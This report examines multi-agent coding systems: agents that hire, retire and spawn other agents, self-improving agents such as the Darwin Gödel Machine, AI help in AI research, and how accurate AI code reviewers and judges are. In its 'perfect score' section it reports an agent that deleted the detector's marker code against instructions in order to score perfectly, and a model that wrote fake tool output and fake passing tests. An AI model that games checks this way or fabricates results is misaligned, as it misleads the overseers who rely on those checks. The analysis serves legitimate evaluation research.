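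Lyu and colleagues also compared TheBotCompany with a single Claude Code agent on five hard programming projects from the ProjDevBench benchmark. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. An automatic judge ran each finished program and awarded it up to 80 points.

| Problem | TheBotCompany | Single agent |
| :- | :- | :- |
| P3 | 48.0 | 0.0 |
| P4 | 61.4 | 68.2 |
| P15 | 71.1 | 62.2 |
| P16 | 62.9 | 80.0 |
| P17 | 22.4 | 7.5 |
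| Mean | 53.2 | 43.6 |

The 9.6-point lead comes entirely from P3. Without that problem, both systems average about 54.5, because TheBotCompany did better on P15 and P17 but worse on P4 and P16. The specification for P16 allowed a compact solution, but the team's division of the work into milestones added unnecessary layers to the program.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the lead to coordination between agents, since the systems used the same model. The systems may also have differed in how often they submitted programs to the judge and received its feedback. On average, TheBotCompany generated 1.65 times as much text per submission. Each score comes from a single run, so a repeat could change the result on P3 and therefore the mean.

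The comparison is even less informative about hiring and retiring, because Lyu and colleagues did not test a version of the system whose team stayed fixed. These practices could have helped, hurt or made no difference. On P4, the team spent about 120 late cycles, roughly 31% of the work, on a bug it could not resolve. The managers were completely free to change their staff, but this did not prevent the waste. If the bug could not be fixed, a new worker would not have helped, and the managers should have stopped work on it.

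The abstract lists patterns of team adaptation among the things measured, but the results include no count of hires or retirements and no test of whether retiring a worker was the right decision. A direct test would restart a project many times from its saved state just before a retirement, with the old worker in some runs and its replacement in others. The database, notes and skill files that TheBotCompany keeps should make this test possible.

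### Dismissal for cost and on recommendation

An agent can be removed even when its work is good. *HASHIRU* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2025) describes a general-purpose system in which a "CEO" agent hires and fires "employee" agents. The CEO may fire an employee because it performs poorly, is idle or is expensive, or because the system is running out of memory. Memory matters because many employees are small models running on the user's own hardware.

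Each new local model incurs a charge, called a starting bonus, for the work of setting it up. The CEO is supposed to replace an agent only if the expected benefit exceeds the costs of the change and any difference in running costs. The charge discourages constant turnover but does not make the CEO's estimate of the benefit more accurate. The paper's four case studies cover cost estimates, new tools, budget control and learning from errors, but none follows a decision to fire an agent.

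OneManCompany copies human personnel management more closely. *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes its periodic evaluations, improvement plans and "automated offboarding" for agents that continue to perform poorly. An improvement plan can change an agent's working principles and skills but not its model. If the agent is then removed, its replacement comes from a catalogue of ready-made agents and may run on different software.

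According to OneManCompany's documentation page *Performance Reviews*, an HR agent assesses agents on the quality of their completed tasks, reliability, collaboration and growth, and can then recommend promotion, an improvement plan or termination. The user, who is the only human in the company, gives final approval, so "automated" may refer to the steps that follow, such as reassigning a terminated agent's unfinished tasks.

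The documentation says that a company will converge on a high-performing team over time, but gives no data to support this. Yu and colleagues report that OneManCompany succeeded on 84.67% of a software development benchmark, at least 15 percentage points more than the systems they compared it with. That figure covers the entire system, including how it plans and reviews work, so it doesn't show whether the HR agent's dismissal recommendations were sound.

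These pages describe a procedure, not an actual dismissal. A search found no case where a coding agent recommended replacing another agent or model and outsiders could check the logs. The search was not exhaustive, and such cases may well exist. Lyu and colleagues have archived TheBotCompany's experiment logs, which may contain managers' reasons for changing their teams. To judge those reasons, a reader would also need to see the work the managers saw.

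## How agents create their successors

An agent that replaces a worker usually has to create the replacement too. People use "spawning a successor" to mean several things. An agent may start a subagent for one part of its task, or hand unfinished work to a fresh instance because its context window is filling up. It may also write a changed version of an agent's code, which then competes with the original. When subagents and fresh instances fail, it is mostly because they started with missing or wrong information. A changed version may have all the information it needs and still be worse than its parent, so it needs testing.

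### Subagents and their briefs

In another demonstration, Osmani had subagents build the first version of Link Shelf. A parent agent divided the job into a data layer, input validation and the server's routes, which connect web addresses to functions. The data and validation subagents worked at the same time. Each wrote its code and a short report, `DATA.md` or `LOGIC.md`. The routes subagent waited for both reports, read them and built the server.

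Like a new teammate in Claude Code, a subagent starts without the parent's conversation. If the developer had told the parent that some bookmarks must stay private, and the parent had left this out of the brief, the routes subagent would probably have published them all. The parent also misses information, because it reads the subagent's report and not the failed attempts behind it. But the parent is still running at that point, so it can notice a gap and send a correction.

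Osmani recommends adding a layer of agents on larger jobs, so that the parent starts two feature leads and each lead starts its own specialists. This keeps the parent's context window clear, but a requirement reaches a specialist only if two briefs include it. If each brief has a 90% chance of including it, the specialist receives it 81% of the time.

### Fresh instances for unfinished work

When an agent's context window fills, the harness can condense the conversation or start again with an empty one. Some developers have it start again before the window fills. In the "Ralph Loop" that Osmani describes, an agent picks a small task from a list, makes the change, runs the checks and commits the code if they pass. The harness then clears the context, and a fresh instance takes the next task.

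The new instance can consult four records: the repository's commit history, a progress log, the task list, and `AGENTS.md`, which holds standing advice for agents. The commit history shows exactly which lines changed, but often not why, and it omits anything the old instance tried and abandoned before committing. The log and the advice file can include reasons, but they contain the old instance's interpretation of what happened, which may be wrong.

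More notes do not always help. Osmani cites research by Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich in which `AGENTS.md` files written by language models lowered success rates by about 3% on average and raised running costs by more than 20%, while files written by developers raised success rates by about 4%. These files describe a project in general, so the result may not apply to a note about one half-finished task. Osmani still advises against letting agents write to `AGENTS.md` directly.

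### Squad: disposable agents and lasting files

Microsoft's *Disposable agents, durable memory* describes Squad, a system for running teams of agents in GitHub Copilot. Squad treats every agent as temporary and keeps the team's memory in text files in the project's repository, where a person can read them, compare versions and undo changes.

1. A coordinator chooses a role and starts an agent. The prompt contains the role's charter, which sets out what the role handles and what it leaves to others, along with the user's request and a list of input files.
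2. The agent reads the role's history, the team's decisions, the current focus and any relevant skill files.
3. It does the work.
4. It adds lasting lessons to the role's history. If it made a decision that affects the team, it writes that to a separate file in an inbox.
5. It exits. A "Scribe" merges the inbox into the shared list of decisions, which every later agent reads before starting work.

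The inbox became necessary after several agents corrupted shared files by writing to them at nearly the same time. Git, the version-control system, sometimes reported no conflict because each agent's edit looked valid.

When an agent exits, anything it didn't write down is lost. But the more it writes down, the more room its notes take up in the next agent's context window. Squad therefore sorts its memory into material that agents always load, material they load when a task needs it, and archives kept only for people. In one benchmark, this reduced the loaded text from 3,540 to 1,601 bytes with no loss of recall. Even the larger figure is only about a page of text, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a project with months of history.

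Microsoft considers condensing memory an unsolved problem. An agent that loses the reason for a decision when its memory is condensed may choose a next step that looks sensible but is based on incomplete information. A reviewer could easily miss this mistake, because the code may be well written but solve a slightly different problem from the intended one.

When a reviewer rejects a file, Squad can also use a hook to stop the original author from editing it again, so another agent or a person has to take over. In Microsoft's example, the hook locks out the "Backend" agent by name, so a new instance with the same name presumably couldn't edit the file either.

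### How one wrong note spreads

Suppose the Link Shelf reviewer has rejected the search code because an apostrophe breaks the database command. The backend worker fixes the search by title but misses the same fault in the search by tag. Its context window is nearly full, so it writes a note for its successor: "All database queries now handle special characters."

The successor reads the note before it opens any code. Its task is to add a search of users' comments, and it copies the tag query because, according to the note, all queries are sound. Its tests use ordinary words and pass. It then records that comment search "follows the team's safe query pattern". The next instance finds two notes that agree, although nobody has tested either query with an apostrophe.

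The successor could have found the mistake in the repository, where the commit shows a change to only one query, but the note gave it no reason to look. The worker could have written a better note by stating that it changed the title query, that a test with an apostrophe passed, and that it had not checked the tag query. The successor could then have repeated the test and known to check the tag query next.

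### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A better handoff gives the next instance better information but doesn't change the agent's program. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), agents rewrite that program. They change the code around the underlying model, including its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps, while the model itself stays fixed. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a benchmark instead.

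1. The system starts with one simple agent that has two tools. One runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them whole.
2. The system chooses a parent from its archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be chosen, and agents that already have many working children are less likely. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
3. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature.
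4. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and builds the feature into its own code. The result is a child, and the parent remains in the archive.
5. The system tests the child on 10 tasks to see whether it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real Python projects, children that solve over 40% of those 60 tasks and rank in the archive's top two get another 140.
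6. Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. The system discards the others.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds of this on SWE-bench and 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks. They then tested the best agents with other models and on the benchmark each agent had not trained on.

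| Test | First agent | Best descendant |
| :- | :- | :- |
| SWE-bench subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench winner, run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench winner, run on o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench winner, tried on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot winner, tried on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

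The drop from 38.0% to 30.7% on Polyglot is probably due in part to selection, since choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to favor an agent that was lucky on those particular tasks. The improvement on the full set is still large, and the transfer results suggest that most of it did not come from tricks specific to one benchmark. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, although transfer in the other direction was much weaker.

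Many of the useful changes were ordinary engineering. One descendant gained a tool for replacing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. Others began to make several attempts at a task and have a model review them and select the best. The starting agent was deliberately simple, so an agent that already has such tools would probably gain less.

Two comparisons help explain the improvement. In one, only the first agent made edits, not its improved descendants, and progress soon levelled off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, and one bad change made all later progress harder.

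### A perfect score from a worse solution

The clearest case of gaming comes from a separate experiment. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a very long context, sometimes wrote a command and passing test results as plain text without running anything. They gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the task of reducing these fabrications.

To detect imitated tool calls, the harness put special markers in the record of each real one. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model had imitated a tool call. The scoring program checked each agent on three tasks and gave up to 2 points. Agent 96 in the archive scored 1.67 with changes that included removing invented tool results from its output. Agent 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector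 found nothing even though the model could still invent results.

A program that selected agents by score alone would have preferred agent 114 to agent 96. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from agents that were editing themselves, and found that gaming was more common when the code was visible. Hiding the code wasn't enough here because agent 114 could still edit the record used to score it. A safer design would keep a second log of tool calls where the agent's code cannot reach it.

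### Scores and descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself, since self-improvement is a coding task. The comparison with a fixed editor gives this some support. But in the line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench, a child scored below its parent at rounds 4 and 56. A rule that kept only agents that outscored their parents would have ended that line at round 4.

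According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead chooses parents using clade-level metaproductivity, a measure based on the performance of a clade, which is an agent together with all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 45% of the tasks and its children average 40%, while agent B solves 40% and its children average 50%. A search guided by each agent's own score would continue from A, but one guided by descendants' scores would continue from B. The measure is useful only to the extent that an agent's own score predicts its descendants' performance poorly, as the two dips suggest it sometimes does. It also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to create and test children before the measure is informative about their parent.

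The Darwin Gödel Machine has fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping children, but newer systems let agents change more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, with gains in several domains. Live-SWE-agent, another system in the survey of self-improving agents, rewrites its tools while working on a software problem, so the old and new versions may never be compared on a benchmark. As agents become able to rewrite more of the process, developers have a greater need for at least one test that the agents cannot change.

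### Models that help build the next model

Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite their own training programs and so produce a new model, but did not attempt this. AI companies already use their current models for parts of that work. In September 2026, Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from below 1% in February to 26% in August.

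"Leads" is level 4 on the research organisation Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from 0 to 5. At this level the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 3 it does large parts of the work under close direction. More than 90% of Anthropic's research and development was at level 3 or above. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, an AI at level 5 would find a problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution on its own. Anthropic found no area of work at that level, so the 26% does not mean that Claude can build its own successor.

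The figure comes from Anthropic's internal work records, including Slack messages. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* ("Anthropic opens up its data") reports that researchers sampled 20% of activities each week in July and that a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks. Anthropic's own models also made the ratings, and they could err even if they had no tendency to favour Claude. For example, a researcher might spend a morning working out an experiment and then type a two-line request. If the records contain only the request and the finished code, Claude will appear to have done nearly everything. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

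The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude halved the time for that part while everything else stayed the same, the whole would take 0.74 + 0.13 = 0.87 of the original time, a speedup of about 15%. Even if that part took no time, the speedup would be only 35%. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if people spend the time they save on checking and repairs. The index doesn't measure quality either, since a task could count as led by Claude even if Claude reached a wrong conclusion.

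The research organisation METR published an outside estimate of the speed in November 2026, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. This is much stronger evidence that AI is speeding up the development of its successors than the 26% is, because METR had extensive access and was not assessing its own work. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR got from that evidence to its estimate.

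## How often reviewers' verdicts are right

Apollo's rejection rate in TheBotCompany doesn't measure how often its verdicts were right, because there was no independent record of which claims should have passed. To measure a reviewer's accuracy, someone first has to sort the work into correct and wrong by a method the reviewer can't influence. One way is to run hidden tests, which neither the code's author nor its reviewer has seen.

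### Two kinds of error

A reviewer's false acceptance rate is the share of all wrong work that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of all correct work that it rejects.

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 changes, of which 20 are wrong. It accepts 80% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Wrong changes | 16 | 4 | 20 |
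| Correct changes | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Of the 100 changes, 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. The reviewer accepts 88, of which 16 (18%) are wrong. Without review, 20% would be wrong, so the review barely helps. Eight of the 12 rejections are mistaken, even though the reviewer rejects only a tenth of the correct changes, because correct changes outnumber wrong ones four to one.

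Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, combines the two error rates:

*J* = share of wrong work rejected + share of correct work accepted − 1

Here *J* is 0.20 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.10. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0, whether it accepts everything, rejects everything or decides at random.

Plain accuracy would be misleading. The reviewer in the example is right about 76 of the 100 changes, but a program that accepted everything would be right about 80. *J* also stays the same when the share of wrong work changes. If 50 of the 100 changes were wrong, the reviewer's *J* would still be 0.10, but 47% of the changes it accepted would be wrong and only a third of its rejections would be mistaken. A developer deciding how far to trust a verdict therefore needs to know both the reviewer's error rates and roughly how much of the incoming work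 is wrong.

*J* gives both kinds of error equal weight, though one is often worse than the other. A team that handles medical records might prefer a strict reviewer to a lenient one with the same *J*.

### Ten models review each other's code

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured these error rates for ten recent models. The code came from a benchmark in which agents worked through chains of requests on real Python projects and often submitted work that failed hidden tests. The experiment had four steps.

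1. Each model supplied 109 wrong implementations that it had submitted as finished. Each of these either failed the hidden tests for its own request or broke a test that had passed before.
2. Cuadron and Gupta paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request, by the same model, from another attempt.
3. They ran the tests on both again and removed anything from the version history that could identify the author.
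4. Each of the ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations and accepted, rejected or abstained on each. This made 21,800 reviews in total.

Each wrong implementation is paired with a correct one by the same author for the same request, which prevents a reviewer from scoring well by guessing. Without the pairing, a reviewer might be right more often than not by rejecting any implementation whose request looked difficult or whose style suggested a weak author.

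| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | *J* | Pairs told apart |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 4.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 | 3.7% |
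| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |

The last column is the share of pairs in which the reviewer rejected the wrong implementation and accepted its correct twin. Undecided reviews count as neither acceptances nor rejections, so *J* can be lower than the two error rates imply. This is why GLM-5.3-Flash's *J* is slightly below zero.

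Seven of the ten reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work. The other three, all GPT models, were strict. They rejected about half or more of the wrong work, but also 41% to 58% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40.4% of the wrong implementations and about 41.6% of the correct ones, so its acceptance is almost no evidence that the code works. On average, the ten models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

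Only Opus 5.5 did noticeably better than chance. Its *J* was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.19), so its advantage over chance is real but small. It accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in 18.8% of the pairs, and did the reverse in about 4%. Astra got 8.6% of the pairs right and more than 7% backwards. In most of the remaining pairs, Astra gave both versions the same verdict, which suggests that its verdicts depended more on the request than on the code.

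In the benchmark's main runs, about 8.6% of submissions were wrong. If Opus 5.5 reviewed 1,000 such submissions at its benchmark error rates, it would reject about 91, of which about 71 would be correct, and 7.3% of those it accepted would be wrong. Astra would reject 585, of which 534 would be correct. A team that redid everything Astra rejected would repeat more than half of its work, and 8.4% of the submissions Astra accepted would still be wrong.

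### What the reviewers could see and run

These results mean more because each reviewer could write and run tests in a fresh copy of the project, not just skim a diff. It had up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time for its tools. The typical run in the main benchmark used between 9 and 37 calls per request, depending on the model, so most reviewers could make more calls to check the code than its author had made to write it.

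Reviewers wrote tests that ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews. Counting only those reviews changes none of the rates by more than two percentage points. But the tests rarely exposed the fault. The wrong implementation failed Opus 5.5's tests and its correct twin passed them in 12.8% of pairs. For every other reviewer, this happened in at most 8.2% of pairs.

A separate trial with four models helps explain why. Each model wrote tests from the request alone, and Cuadron and Gupta ran them on the human developers' correct code. That code passed only 30% to 56% of the test suites. A reviewer's tests check the code against the reviewer's reading of the request, so when that reading is wrong, the tests produce a wrong verdict that looks well supported.

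The reviewers could not see the hidden tests or ask anyone what the request meant. Cuadron and Gupta limit their conclusion to reviewers given the same information, and several features of the setup could make the models look worse than they would in practice.

**Broken older features.** Some wrong implementations did what the current request asked but broke something built earlier. These made up 38.5% of the first failures in the benchmark's chains. Nearly all the wrong implementations in the review were built on projects with no earlier failure, so the share among them is probably similar. A reviewer that knows only the current request may have no description of the older feature to check against, which could explain many of the misses, but not most of those by the lenient reviewers. A reviewer that missed every such case and caught everything else would have rejected about 60% of the wrong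 implementations, while Opus 5.5 rejected 23%.

Some implementations labelled wrong may have been acceptable, because the hidden tests were sometimes stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. When a model re-examined suspicious failures from the main runs, it attributed 795 of 4,787 failures (about 17%) to the tests. If the same share of the "wrong" implementations in the review were acceptable and Opus 5.5 had accepted all of them, its false acceptance rate on the rest would be 72%, and its *J* would rise to about 0.20. The true effect may be smaller, because in every pair the same model had passed the tests for the same request in another attempt.

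**Difficult cases.** The authors had submitted all of this code as finished, usually after running their own tests, so most of the obvious bugs were already gone. A reviewer would probably catch a larger share of the mistakes in first drafts, but reviewers in a real team also mostly see code that its author believes is finished.

Each verdict came from one agent judging a whole implementation. The experiment didn't test a team of reviewers like the one in Anthropic's Code Review. Such a team might catch more, but it would need to do much better than its members do alone.

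The projects' small size should have helped the reviewers. Half of the 140 projects had fewer than about 425 lines of code at the start of their first chain, few enough for a reviewer to read in full. The experiment had no human reviewers, and people might also do badly on the same pairs.

### Anthropic's reported results

When Anthropic launched its reviewer, Code Review, in March 2026, it reported that its engineers had marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. It also reported that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54% after the company began using the system. In one case, a one-line change looked routine but would have broken a service's login checks. Code Review flagged it as critical, and the engineer said they would not have caught the problem alone.

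Between June and September 2026, the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%, according to @IT.

| Reported figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Under 1% of findings marked incorrect | How often engineers objected to a comment | Bugs that received no comment, and wrong comments that nobody marked |
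| Substantive comments on 54% of pull requests | How often a review gave the author something to consider | Whether the other 46% were sound |
| Share of reverted changes down by over 40% | How often the team undid a merged change | Bugs that nobody noticed, or that the team fixed without a revert |

The fall in reverts is the most valuable of these figures because it measures what happened after the code was merged. It is good evidence that the team's process as a whole did not collapse as output grew, but weak evidence about the reviewing agents. The process also includes automated tests, a security review, trials with Anthropic's own staff and gradual release to customers. Any of these could have prevented reverts, and so could better code from newer models.

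The revert rate can also fall without any change in quality. The team can switch off many new features without reverting the code behind them, so a serious bug may never appear in the count. The rate would also fall if a larger share of the changes were small and safe, even if the risky ones were as faulty as before. The team published its figures in mid-October, which left only a few weeks for problems to appear in changes merged in September. A lower rate also doesn't necessarily mean fewer reverts. If the number of changes doubled and the reverted share fell by 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before.

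Osmani, Lunt and Wang describe the team's aim as spending as little human time on review as possible without increasing reverts or incidents, and they don't present the reverts as a measure of the reviewer. The figures show that the team is meeting its aim, but a reviewer that misses many bugs could still help it do that if the other checks catch them.

### Few false alarms and many missed faults

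Anthropic's figure of under 1% and BOBA's figure of 77% or more for the Claude models are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's is a share of the findings that the system posted, which exclude any bug that no agent noticed.

Suppose a month's pull requests contain 300 bugs, and a reviewer posts 100 comments, 99 of which each identify a different bug. Only 1% of its comments are wrong, so engineers have good reason to trust them, but it has missed 201 bugs, or 67%. A reviewer that comments only when it is very sure will tend to raise few false alarms and miss many bugs. The verification step in Code Review strengthens this tendency by discarding doubtful findings.

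BOBA's lenient reviewers show the same pattern. Opus 5 accepted 88.9% of the incorrect implementations but rejected only 2.8% of the correct ones, so an author whose code was correct would rarely have had reason to complain about the review.

A false rejection rate of 2.8% means that the reviewer rejected 2.8% of the correct work, not that 2.8% of its findings were wrong. In the worked example, the reviewer rejected 10% of the correct work, yet two-thirds of its rejections were mistaken. Anthropic's figure, if accurate, is therefore more impressive than BOBA's low false rejection rates. Part of the difference may come from what counts as correct. A comment about a minor flaw, or about an old bug near the changed lines, can be right even when the change does everything the developer asked for.

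The number of findings marked "incorrect" may also be low partly because a finding is counted only if an engineer notices the mistake and marks it. If the engineer ignores a wrong comment, or makes a harmless change to satisfy it, the error isn't counted. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the Claude Code codebase in mind. The less an engineer knows about the surrounding code, the harder it is to dispute a plausible comment.

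Anthropic's review system reported fewer findings per line in large changes than in small ones. Pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines received 7.5 findings on average, and those with fewer than 50 received 0.5. That is at most 7.5 findings per 1,000 lines in the large changes and at least 10 per 1,000 in the small ones. The reviewer may miss more when it has more to read, or large changes may contain more repetitive code with fewer bugs. The published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

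In their own logs, the programmer paddo found 51 reviews in which another model checked a change that Claude had already reviewed. Of these, 29 reported at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let a user read someone else's files. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and a single pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Claude had also reviewed at medium effort, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after its review. The logs show that Claude's reviews can miss serious bugs in ordinary work, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

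To estimate how many bugs a reviewer misses, a company needs to test it on known bugs. According to paddo, Anthropic turns every past incident into a test case and keeps a change to its reviewer only if the score rises. These tests are a better guide to missed bugs than engineers' complaints about the reviewer's comments. However, they cover only bugs that caused an incident, so they would underrepresent, for instance, calculations that quietly return wrong results.

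### Judges that compare two answers

In other benchmarks, a model compares two pieces of code and picks the better one. This is closer to what an orchestrator does when it chooses among several workers' attempts than to what a reviewer does when it accepts or rejects one change. A simple way to test whether the model's choice depends on the code is to swap the order of the two pieces or change the text around them.

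*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) tested judges on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and found that swapping the order changed many judges' accuracy. Qwen3-32B did better on code-writing tasks when the correct answer came first, but better on repair tasks when it came second, so a developer couldn't correct for the bias with one fixed adjustment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, was the least affected. The models tested are now more than a year old, so there is some reason to expect less of this bias today. The judges' accuracy also varied with which model had written the answers, which suggests that they were influenced by style or formatting as well as correctness.

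Newer work still finds that the order of the answers affects models' verdicts. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two pieces of code developers would prefer. It compared each judge's overall accuracy with a measure that takes the order of the answers into account. The two differed by 8% to 24% for general-purpose models and by 10% to 45% for models specially trained as judges. Reward models had no such gap because they score each answer separately, but they were less accurate overall. Good results on established judging benchmarks also did little to predict how well a model would match developers' choices. The study measures agreement with developers, not correctness, since developers can prefer code that is wrong.

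A judge's average accuracy can hide how much its choices depend on the order of the answers. Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers and picks the correct one 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. Its average accuracy is 75%, but it is right in both orders for only 50% to 60% of pairs. For 30% to 50% of pairs, its choice changes when the order is swapped.

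Wording can have a similar effect. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a judge by attaching misleading cues to one of two answers. Even without cues, the judge did better when the correct answer came second. Its accuracy fell when the cues accompanied the wrong answer, and two of the cues caused large drops on code-repair tasks. The same kind of cue can raise accuracy when it accompanies the correct answer, so a high score doesn't prove that a judge has resisted the cue. A small model is probably easier to sway than the models companies use for review, so their accuracy may not drop as much.

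In a team of agents, such cues come from the agents themselves. A worker that describes its patch as "refined and fully tested" could sway the reviewer even though the description doesn't change the code.

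## Which model should review which

Developers who use one model to review another's code get two pieces of advice. The first is to choose a reviewer from a different family (one company's line of related models, such as Claude or GPT), because related models tend to miss the same bugs. The second is to choose a reviewer at least as capable as the model that wrote the code, whatever its family. The two conflict when the only model available from another family is weaker than the one that wrote the code. The evidence favours putting capability first and using family to choose between models of similar strength, but few experiments have tested either piece of advice on code.

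GitHub's command-line coding agent uses models from different companies to review each other's work. When a developer runs Claude in it, a second agent called Rubber Duck uses a GPT model to review the plans, code and tests. GitHub argues that a model reviewing its own work has the blind spots of its own training. Since May 2026, Claude has also reviewed GPT's sessions, according to GitHub (2026). In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), the researcher Zuodong Xiang argues for choosing reviewers by capability. He compares a weak model rewriting a strong model's code to a junior programmer rewriting a principal engineer's work.

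### When two reviewers miss the same faults

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same faults, both miss 20%, and the second review adds nothing. In general:

share that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If one reviewer misses 20% of bugs and a second misses 60% of those, the pair misses 12%. A single reviewer that missed 10% would do better. Using a second reviewer from a different model family helps only if it lowers that 60%, and a more capable reviewer can lower it too.

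When either of two reviewers can block a change, they block more correct changes if their mistakes are independent than if they make the same ones. If each wrongly objects to 10% of correct changes, the pair blocks 19% of them when their mistakes are independent, compared with 10% when their mistakes coincide.

Repeating a review with the same model can still help, because two runs rarely miss exactly the same faults. In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Danjou describes running many review agents on one base model, each told to attack the change from a different direction. He accepts that they share blind spots but argues that only one has to notice a problem. He says he cannot cleanly prove that the method catches more than he would alone.

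### How alike models' mistakes are

Most measurements of shared errors come from multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to see whether two models gave the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 such questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen at random. With accuracy held constant, coming from the same company raised this agreement by only 2.2 percentage points, and by 6.6 points in a larger set of 349 models. Using models from different companies therefore removes only a small part of the overlap.

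Accuracy matters as well. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with the formula

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On questions with two options, two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% by chance, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues calculated agreement from the probabilities that the models gave each option, and compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found the same trend. This weakens the case for mixing families,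 since developers would most want to combine the strongest models from different companies.

Shared errors also limit how much voting helps. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

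A program can be wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so these percentages don't carry over to code. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents from several companies write the same program, which decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 versions that had passed an initial test. At least two versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, whereas independent errors would have produced about 115. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification, which a reviewer from another model family would also have to interpret.

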